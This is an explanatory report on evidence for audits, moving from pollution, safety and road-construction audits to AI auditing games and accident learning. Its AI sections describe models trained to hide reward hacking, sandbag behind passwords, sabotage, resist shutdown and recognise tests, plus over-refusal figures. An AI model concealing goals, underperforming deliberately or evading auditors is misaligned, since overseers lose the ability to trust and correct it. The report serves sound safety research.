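Economic models explain why an auditor might go easy on a paying client, but they can't show how often this happens. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), measured this directly. Factories there with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors for half the factories and left the old system in place for the rest.

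### The Gujarat auditor trial

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons a year, samples its wastewater and air emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution board. The written safeguards appear strict. Audit teams need technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can decertify auditors who file false reports.

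But the plants hired and paid their auditors, and regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit under the old system, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010.

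| | Old system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Second measurement | A sample late in the second year, with no effect on auditors | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

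Engineering colleges took the second measurements, testing for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Under the reformed system, their staff usually visited within about ten days of the auditor. Auditors knew that one reading in five would be checked, but not which one.

The old system was largely corrupt. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, while the second measurements showed that 59 per cent were above it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading looks compliant without looking suspiciously good, but only 19 per cent belonged there.

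Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant when they were not. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

These results give an estimate of the false-pass rate, which was central to the decision model. Under the old system, about 44 per cent of readings were really over the limit, and auditors passed roughly 65 per cent of those. Under the reformed system, they passed roughly 14 per cent of the readings over the limit. Both false-pass rates are minimums, because wrongly failed readings cancel some of the false passes, and the second is probably the more understated. In the worked example in which 80 of 100 systems were safe, a pass justified deployment only if auditors passed fewer than 36 per cent of unsafe systems. The false-pass rate in Gujarat was far above that level before the reform and apparently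 well below it afterwards.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed group than at a plant outside it. So the improvement can't be explained by honest firms volunteering for the reform, and a regulator who only looked for auditors of good character would have missed most of the problem.

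### What happened to pollution

Duflo and colleagues surveyed emissions at 408 of the plants about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

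The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Accurate audits gave the pollution board better information about every plant, but nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest ones, because only they had much reason to fear penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70 per cent where the reading was above ten times the limit.

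There is little sign that the reform reduced industrial activity. The volume of wastewater did not change, which suggests that plants cleaned their effluent rather than producing less. Most plants missing from the final survey had closed, and slightly fewer were missing from the reformed group. The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but their estimate of cleanup spending includes only equipment.

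The reform also did not get more plants to file audit reports. In both groups, around 30 per cent filed none in a typical year. These seem to have included especially dirty plants, since a plant far over the limit may prefer risking a penalty for not filing to facing an almost certain one for reporting honestly.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial can't show how much each part of the reform contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, so they introduced random assignment, the flat fee from a central pool and the second measurements together. They then offered the accuracy bonus to all auditors in the reformed group at the start of the second year. Nobody has tested the central pool on its own, so a government that copied only that part couldn't rely on the trial's results.

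Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with occasional checks. If auditors received higher fees but nobody checked them, they could keep the money or hand some of it back to the plant. If auditors were assigned at random but paid less than the cost of sampling, they still couldn't afford to do the work.

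The evidence on two parts of the reform, the bonus and the second measurements, is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began, while reports in the other group stayed flat. This is consistent with the bonus making auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so some other change at the start of the year could be responsible. Late in the trial, audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent second measurement there, apparently because they had realised that someone might check those plants too.

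### Safety inspections in California

The strongest experimental evidence on whether checks reduce activity comes from workplace safety. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. According to a US Department of Labor review, they looked at how each group changed over time, which removes differences that existed before the inspections.

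Levine (2012) reported the results in testimony to a House of Representatives committee. Inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. If both figures cover the same injuries, the average cost of an injury fell by about 19 per cent, so inspections probably reduced the average severity of injuries as well as their number. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

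Failing to detect job losses doesn't prove there were none, since a small loss would be hard to detect among 818 workplaces. But serious economic damage from the inspections should have shown up in at least one of these measures.

In the four-cell table of safe and unsafe systems, these inspections mostly made unsafe workplaces safer while they kept operating. That adds to the safe range even if buyers' trust in the product doesn't change. But the workplaces didn't have to pass an inspection before opening, so the study doesn't show whether a compulsory check before an AI system's release would hold back safe systems. It is better evidence about inspecting systems already in use, such as a hospital's diagnostic software or an employer's hiring tool.

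### Audits of Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether government audits reduce theft in a country where the auditors might be corrupt. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 per village. The usual chance of an audit was 4 per cent. Before construction began, Olken's field staff told randomly chosen villages that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting. The government audit agency later confirmed the audit by letter.

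To measure theft, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost in honest construction, so the team also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

About 28 per cent of reported road spending was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with 19 per cent in villages that were. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and which spending is included, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance. Olken settles on about 8 points. The 2005 working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* judged that this reduction more than covered the cost of the audits.

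Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs. This is encouraging for regimes that can't check everything. Conner (2007), in *Crushing Corruption*, reports Olken's view that a prominent letter announcing a 20 per cent chance of an audit would make people more accountable. The Indonesian trial didn't test that, though Gujarat's auditors did improve under the wider reform, which included a second measurement of 20 per cent of their readings.

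Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming, probably because the auditors rarely found proof of theft. They found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or a tender that hadn't followed the rules. Villages with better administrative scores did have less money missing, so these problems were related to theft, but criminal prosecutions were unusual. Olken found that audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, reducing missing spending to an estimated 6 per cent. As in Gujarat, people responded most when a bad finding had consequences for them.

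Audits may also have shifted some of the misconduct into hiring for the construction jobs, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, compared with an overall rate of 30 per cent. Olken finds somewhat more support for the view that hiring relatives replaced theft than for the view that it was an honest attempt to find reliable workers. An AI audit that covers only a few named dangers could similarly lead developers to move effort away from the dangers nobody tests.

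Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. In some villages, the team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for the money. In others, it added anonymous comment forms. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but neither method had a clear effect on total missing spending. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to the meetings and fought for their pay. Villagers seem to have known more about missing materials, such as gravel, than about missing wages, but nobody in particular stood to gain from recovering the materials.

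In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined this experiment and found that involving villagers did substantially reduce missing spending, but only where there was no official audit. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when a credible authority is already doing it. If they are right, introducing official AI audits may lead journalists, customers and independent researchers to scrutinize AI systems less.

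### Debriefs

Inspections and audits work partly because people fear what the checker will find. Debriefs, or after-action reviews, are supposed to improve performance by helping people learn from what they have just done. The US Army has used them for decades, and hospitals and airlines have adopted them too.

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled the results of 31 studies, with 46 separate samples and 2,136 participants. To count as a debrief, a session had to meet four conditions:

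- Participants worked out lessons for themselves and did not just receive feedback.
- The purpose was to improve, and not to judge or punish.
- The discussion was about specific events.
- Information came from more than one source, such as several team members, an observer or a video.

On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe as an improvement of about 25 per cent. An effect of this size would put the average debriefed participant at roughly the 75th percentile of those who had no debrief, 25 percentile points above the median, but it doesn't imply that people made a quarter fewer mistakes.

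Debriefs had a similar average effect for teams and individuals, in simulations and real work, and in medical and other settings. They worked better when the participants, topic and assessment matched, for example when a whole team took part, discussed its teamwork and was then assessed as a team. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found weaker evidence that a facilitator and a structured discussion may help.

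An Australian Catholic University guide to debriefing learners concludes that debriefs improve performance in healthcare. It draws on two meta-analyses, one of 61 studies and one of 31 that matches the one described above. But it gives the 31-study meta-analysis a modest rating for overall quality, because it mixes randomised and non-randomised studies and their results vary widely. The average of 0.67 is therefore a poor predictor of the result in any one organisation.

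The meta-analysis also can't show whether blame-free sessions work better than others, because it included only blame-free ones. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli support this condition with research on staff appraisals, in which people rate others less accurately when decisions depend on the rating, and become more defensive and share less when they expect to be punished. That is a reasonable argument for keeping reviews separate from enforcement, but it comes from a different setting. It also conflicts with the results in Gujarat and Indonesia, where consequences made people behave better. A regime could use both approaches by letting staff speak freely in an internal review while outside auditors check the facts and can impose penalties. Neither the audit trials nor the debrief studies tested this combination.

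A debrief among colleagues who remember what they did is also simpler than an inquiry into an AI failure, where investigators may have to reconstruct the actions of hundreds of software agents from logs. Organisations' records after real accidents are better evidence about learning from such inquiries.

### How much of this applies to AI

The Gujarat trial is the most relevant to AI policy because the new laws in Illinois and California let companies choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's old audit system did. The laws include some safeguards against conflicts of interest, but so did Gujarat's system, and its auditors still passed most of the readings they should have failed.

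AI auditors might do better, since a firm with a few famous clients has a lot to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation can matter more in concentrated markets, but say recent American experience suggests that even very concentrated ones need regulatory oversight to keep reports reliable. They also caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. I think the trial puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a developer can choose and pay its auditor without affecting the findings, though we can't use it to predict how large the effect would be.

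Copying the reform would be harder. Random assignment would have little effect with only a handful of frontier developers and few firms able to audit them. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in complex settings. A regulator could still choose the auditor, set the fee and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

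The second team would need the same version of the model, which the developer might have replaced within weeks. Repeating an audit also works best when the tests follow a fixed procedure. When auditors search freely for unexpected dangers, two honest teams can find different ones. If auditors earned a bonus for agreement, as in Gujarat, a team would then lose it for finding a danger the other had missed.

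The Gujarat trial provides evidence about auditors who knew how to measure pollution but had little incentive to report it honestly. It doesn't show whether AI auditors can tell if a model is safe, which they may be unable to do even with good incentives. That question needs separate tests of how well auditors find faults.

Surprise visits may also be less useful for AI. Plants in both groups knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, but they couldn't prepare for an unannounced second measurement. Keeping an AI test secret from the developer doesn't help if the model can recognise a test.

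All three trials of audits and inspections measured harms common enough to count across hundreds of similar sites. Nobody could run such a trial on catastrophic failures at frontier AI developers, because there are too few developers and there may be too few failures to compare. A trial would be more promising among the many hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. A regulator could inspect a random selection of them and compare their errors, complaints and continued use of AI with those at the rest.

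A regulator of AI in hospitals would first have to establish reliable records of harm before it could choose where to send inspectors or find out whether their visits had helped. The team that studied California later ran a large trial of a federal programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The programme can find these workplaces because American employers record injuries in a standard form.

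## Tests of whether auditors find known faults in AI models

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues could tell how often auditors were wrong because engineers measured the same emissions again soon afterwards. AI researchers usually have no comparable way to check an auditor's report that a model has no hidden faults, so they test auditors on models with faults they have planted. In these tests, called auditing games, one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another team tries to find the fault without knowing what it is.

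### Four teams and one hidden objective

Several later auditing games build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from a grader without doing what the grader is meant to reward, and then trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

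That result alone can't show how much the teams' access mattered. Teams differ in skill, and each can play only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, avoided these problems by giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which expose some of a model's internal computations. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

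Searching the training data and using the interpretability tools were key to winning the game. An outside auditor who can only chat with a public product has neither the data nor the tools. Searching the data also helps only if the fault has left recognisable traces there. The researchers had used this game to develop their agents, so the success rates may not hold for other models.

### Adding clean models to the game

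A test of auditors should include normal models as well as faulty ones, because otherwise an auditor who flagged every model would get a perfect score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included normal models, some of which were meant to look suspicious. A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally. The red team could also add harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

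To win, a "blue team" of three or four people had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for each faulty model and 50 per cent or less for each clean one, and support its accusations with understandable evidence. In the first phase, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it could also train the models on a few correct answers.

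In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two clean versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and identify the saboteurs.

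| | Sandbagging game, phase 1 | Sandbagging game, phase 2 | Sabotage game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human effort | 160 hours | 80 more hours | Up to 2 hours |
| Faulty models found | 1 of 2 | At least 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | At least 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The only model the blue team cleared in phase 1 was a sandbagger, so the team's approval would have misled a buyer. The two games differed mainly in how much effort went into fooling the auditor. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to avoid detection or design the clean models to look suspicious, but Taylor and colleagues did both. Their game is a fair test of auditing a dishonest developer, though it may be too harsh a test of auditing an honest one.

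In the sabotage game, Bowman, the human reviewer, found the evidence against two of the three saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only the third, so a regulator who received only the summary would have missed the other two. The auditor had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with those two, but this evidence was lost when the software averaged scores across thousands of conversations, many of which contained minor misbehaviour.

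Taylor and colleagues found that repairing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. They recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging, since they can do so without knowing which models need it. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to repair than models that underperform for their own reasons.

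Neither game involved enough models to estimate an error rate. An auditor who misses 63 per cent of faulty models would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty, and one who wrongly flags 78 per cent of clean models would clear two out of two about as often. An auditor would have to catch at least seven faulty models without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that they pass fewer than 36 per cent of unsafe systems, the limit in the earlier worked example. Showing that the rate is below 10 per cent would take at least 29.

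### Automated auditors on 56 models

AI agents make tests of that size affordable. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

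| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | About 35% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

How a developer trains a model affects these results as much as the auditor's tools do. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of investigations of the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of investigations of the hardest group, which had learned their behaviour from examples and then received the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession. For that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

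Access to internals helped less than Anthropic's earlier experiment had suggested. Tools that used this access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use a good tool, or followed false leads from a bad one. For example, adjusting models to be more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have. So a law that gives auditors deep access may achieve little unless they also have the skill and time to use it. More capable agents, or people, might do better than the small model in this experiment.

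Auditors with less access can still find faults that appear in ordinary conversation. Using chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. It rarely found a model's habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because it had to think of posing as a researcher to see it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five standard methods that rely on a model's answers, and none detected an implanted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

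All 56 models in the benchmark have a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a clean model. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would score well but be useless for deciding which models to release. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes such false alarms in an experiment where an AI auditor read a model's answers to questions about hidden goals. When the instructions forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that a clean model had none. Most of the false alarms were about something vague and benign that could apply to almost any model.

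Counting false alarms also requires truly clean models, which are hard to guarantee. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested automated audits of scientific results and data, and found that the auditor flagged genuine defects in items that were supposed to have none. The same could happen with AI models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had, and one of the clean models in the sabotage game gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another AI.

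### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Both used public developer interfaces, and each relaxed some external safety filters so that the other could test the underlying models. They exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings, then published on the same day in August.

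| Subject | Tester | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than the Claude models; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 |
| Excessive agreement with users | Anthropic | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
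| Resisting tricks to obtain forbidden content | OpenAI | Claude models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Neither company presented these results as a ranking, and no model did best on everything. A single score would be misleading. On the factual questions, for example, a model that refuses 70 per cent of them avoids many errors but is much less useful, and a hospital and a search engine company would weigh errors against usefulness differently.

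The tests also suited some models better than others. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using its tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's own models, so the attacks would naturally work less well on Claude.

Both companies used AI models to score many of the answers, and these graders made mistakes. When OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures on one test of resistance to tricks, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader often counted a polite redirection as compliance. Results also differed between auditors within a single company. In most of Anthropic's tests, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better, but a second automated auditor,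 which chose its own scenarios, found no such advantage when it looked for harmful answers.

The exercise was still useful, because each company tested for problems the other had studied less. OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. But nobody had planted faults in these models, so neither company could count what its tests had missed. Bowman and colleagues write that they remain uncertain about "both their precision and their recall", meaning the share of the tests' alarms that are real and the share of real problems the tests find.

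### From the test to ordinary use

Even an accurate test covers only some of the situations a model will encounter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits in which a model is given a task and has an opportunity to weaken a control over itself, though the task does not require it. The audits used 16 scenarios, and one reported rate at which a model stayed active without authorisation came entirely from a single scenario. Dropping that scenario would have cut the rate to zero, and adding several like it could have raised the rate considerably. Such a rate is evidence that a behaviour can occur, but not a forecast of how often it will.

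A model can also score well because it doesn't notice the temptation a test is meant to present. In the same audits, several models never tried to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown, but transcripts showed that they hadn't noticed the shutdown would interrupt their work. A more capable model might notice, and the earlier score then wouldn't help predict what it would do.

Capable models may also recognise that they are being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can do this and change their behaviour as a result. In the sabotage game, one saboteur model wrote in its reasoning that a request might be a test, and that behaving well might earn it more autonomy for later sabotage. The auditor could read that reasoning, which made the model easy to catch. A model that behaved well during tests and left no such record would be much harder to identify, and Treutlein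 and colleagues did not test one.

Tests are often easy to tell from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it is to tell Petri's conversations from real ones. In audits for reward hacking, the average score was 4.6 per cent. It rose to 32.8 per cent when they gave Petri material from real deployments, including instructions, tool descriptions and code. This is another reason to give auditors access to a developer's internal material, even if they never examine the model's internals.

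Making the tests more realistic did not significantly change how often the models engaged in reward hacking. The models may have behaved the same whether or not they recognised a test, or they may still have recognised the improved tests, in which case the comparison couldn't show whether recognition affects behaviour. A developer could get better evidence by comparing test results with records of the same model in use, although subtle sabotage that looks like an honest mistake might go unnoticed in both.

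### Error rates for the deployment model

Miss rates are easiest to estimate for automated auditors looking for planted faults. In *AuditBench*, the best tool missed 42 per cent of these faults overall, above the 36 per cent limit in the worked example. It missed only about 13 per cent in the easiest group of models, but in the hardest group the average tool missed 78 per cent. Whether a pass would justify deployment therefore depends on which group real models resemble, which is not known. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, because they may be spread more widely through a model.

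An auditor can miss a fault without wrongly passing the model, since the fault may not matter for the intended use. When auditors do find a fault, someone still has to decide what to do about it, and none of these experiments tested that decision. To estimate the false-pass rate, an experiment would have to use models with faults that make them unsafe for a specified use, and have auditors approve or reject them for that use.

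Researchers know even less about false fails. The two games with clean models included five such models in total, and auditors wrongly flagged three. Averaging these results would be meaningless, since one team designed its clean models to look faulty and the other didn't. Researchers could get better estimates by making as many nearly clean models as they can afford, but the results would apply only to similar models and the same auditing methods.

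Nobody can currently estimate how often human-led audits of real frontier models pass unsafe models or fail safe ones. Accidents after release reveal only some of the false passes, and false fails leave even less evidence. The share of models that were safe to begin with is also unknown, so even with accurate error rates, a buyer could not calculate the probability that an approved model is safe.

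## How organisations learn from accidents and near misses

When an auditor approves an unsafe AI system, people may discover this only through an accident after release. Whether later systems become safer then depends on what the organisations involved learn from the accident. Aviation and spaceflight have decades of records of how organisations learn from accidents. Under US regulations, an aviation accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety. Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, count as incidents.

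### From failure to lesson

A failure improves safety only if someone notices it, reports it, works out its causes, changes a practice, checks that the change worked, and tells others who face the same danger. Organisations can go wrong at any of these steps.

People often don't recognise a failure when things turn out well. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow it up, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In January 2003 foam broke off during Columbia's launch, and the damage led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. A major investigation followed, with 29 recommended changes.

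People who notice a problem may not report it, especially if they expect blame. If they do, the analysis may stop at the last person who made a mistake. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) argues that accidents in complex systems come from many interacting causes, so looking for one broken part or careless person is misleading. Related reports can also sit in separate files. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) gives the example of the FBI before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two of its field divisions had warned about al-Qaeda members seeking flight training, but its computers could search only for single words, so agents could not have looked up "flight schools".

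An organisation that blames one person may dismiss them and consider the problem solved. Even a good remedy can have side effects that go unnoticed without a later check. For example, airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, learned from voluntary reports that the system sometimes gave false warnings and that pilots were starting to ignore it. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, two changes then reduced the number of false warnings pilots reported.

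Lessons may also stay inside the organisation that learned them. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000, as Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) note in *Learning from Complexity*.

### Failed rocket launches

Unlike the debrief experiments, studies of accidents follow whole organisations over many years, but researchers cannot assign accidents at random. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai asked whether organisations that launch rockets improve because of their successes or their failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they reviewed more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. They used logistic regression to estimate how an organisation's record affected the chance that its next launch would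 fail.

Launch organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, they also kept an estimated 89 per cent of the knowledge they gained from failures, compared with 34 per cent of the knowledge from successes. These estimates are based on how quickly past launches stop predicting the results of new ones, not on tests of what engineers remembered.

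Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, show that the usual statistical method can find learning where there is none. If nobody learned anything, every launch might have the same 1 per cent chance of failure. Grouping these launches by the number of failures before them would make each group, except possibly the last, a run of successes that ends in a failure, because a failure moves the next launch into the next group. Within a group, failure would therefore come when the count of past successes is highest. A regression that includes counts of both past successes and past failures will then make successes look harmful and failures look helpful.

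The method also makes such results look more certain than they are. In simulations without any learning, it produced statistically significant results about half the time, when it should do so 5 per cent of the time.

Bennett and Snyder also applied the method to American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. Past deaths appeared to make later operations safer, but the method found an effect about twice as large in simulated data with no learning. They then used a better method to test whether a death affected the next few operations at the same hospital. After a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, against an average of about 1.2 per cent. This comparison shows no sign of quick learning, though it would miss lessons that take months to put into practice.

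Bennett and Snyder include Madsen and Desai's launch study among the papers that use the doubtful method. They did not re-analyse its data, and they accept that its other controls may reduce the problem. Still, the study is weak evidence that organisations learn more from failure than from success, and the 89 and 34 per cent figures deserve little weight.

Experiments on individuals don't settle the matter either. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, gave 1,674 people questions with two possible answers and told them whether they were right. Either kind of feedback reveals the correct answer, but people learned less when told they were wrong. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out a flaw in the scoring. Someone who learned nothing and repeated their first answer would score well after a success and badly after a failure.

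### Airline accidents with simple and complex causes

Haunschild and Sullivan studied which accidents airlines learn from. Their data cover 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes of each event into 23 categories and measured variety with the formula

variety = −Σ *Pᵢ* ln *Pᵢ*,

where *Pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with one kind of cause scores 0, and one with four equally common kinds scores 1.39. They then tested whether airlines whose events over the previous three years had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents.

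The airlines averaged about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event predicted a rate 0.88 lower, or about a fifth. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across all of an airline's events predicted a rate 1.66 lower, or about two-fifths. Airlines with more varied experience also had fewer pilot errors later.

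One airline executive described two accidents with different immediate causes. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The contrast led the airline to look more closely, and it found that pressure to depart on time had contributed to both.

Repeating the same type of error helped much less. Past errors of one type predicted fewer later errors of that type only among events with a single cause.

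Specialist airlines, which have few types of aircraft, were the main ones to benefit from accidents with varied causes. The largest carriers did not, and improved instead as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organisations find complex lessons harder to use. If this also holds for AI, a large developer may learn less from its own failures than a small one, and depend more on what other developers disclose.

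Bennett and Snyder list this study too, but their criticism applies less to it. Haunschild and Sullivan used only the previous three years' events, which is close to the method Bennett and Snyder recommend, and their main result concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of failures. But the data can't show why airlines with varied accidents improved. The airlines may have investigated more deeply, or the pilots may have learned more.

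### Near misses that airlines ignore

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines learn from near misses as well as accidents. The data covered 64 American airlines, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). The regressions compared each airline with itself over time.

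Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with an obvious danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They did not improve after near misses that seemed harmless, such as faulty cockpit displays, poor handling of the aircraft after touchdown, congestion on taxiways and false alarms.

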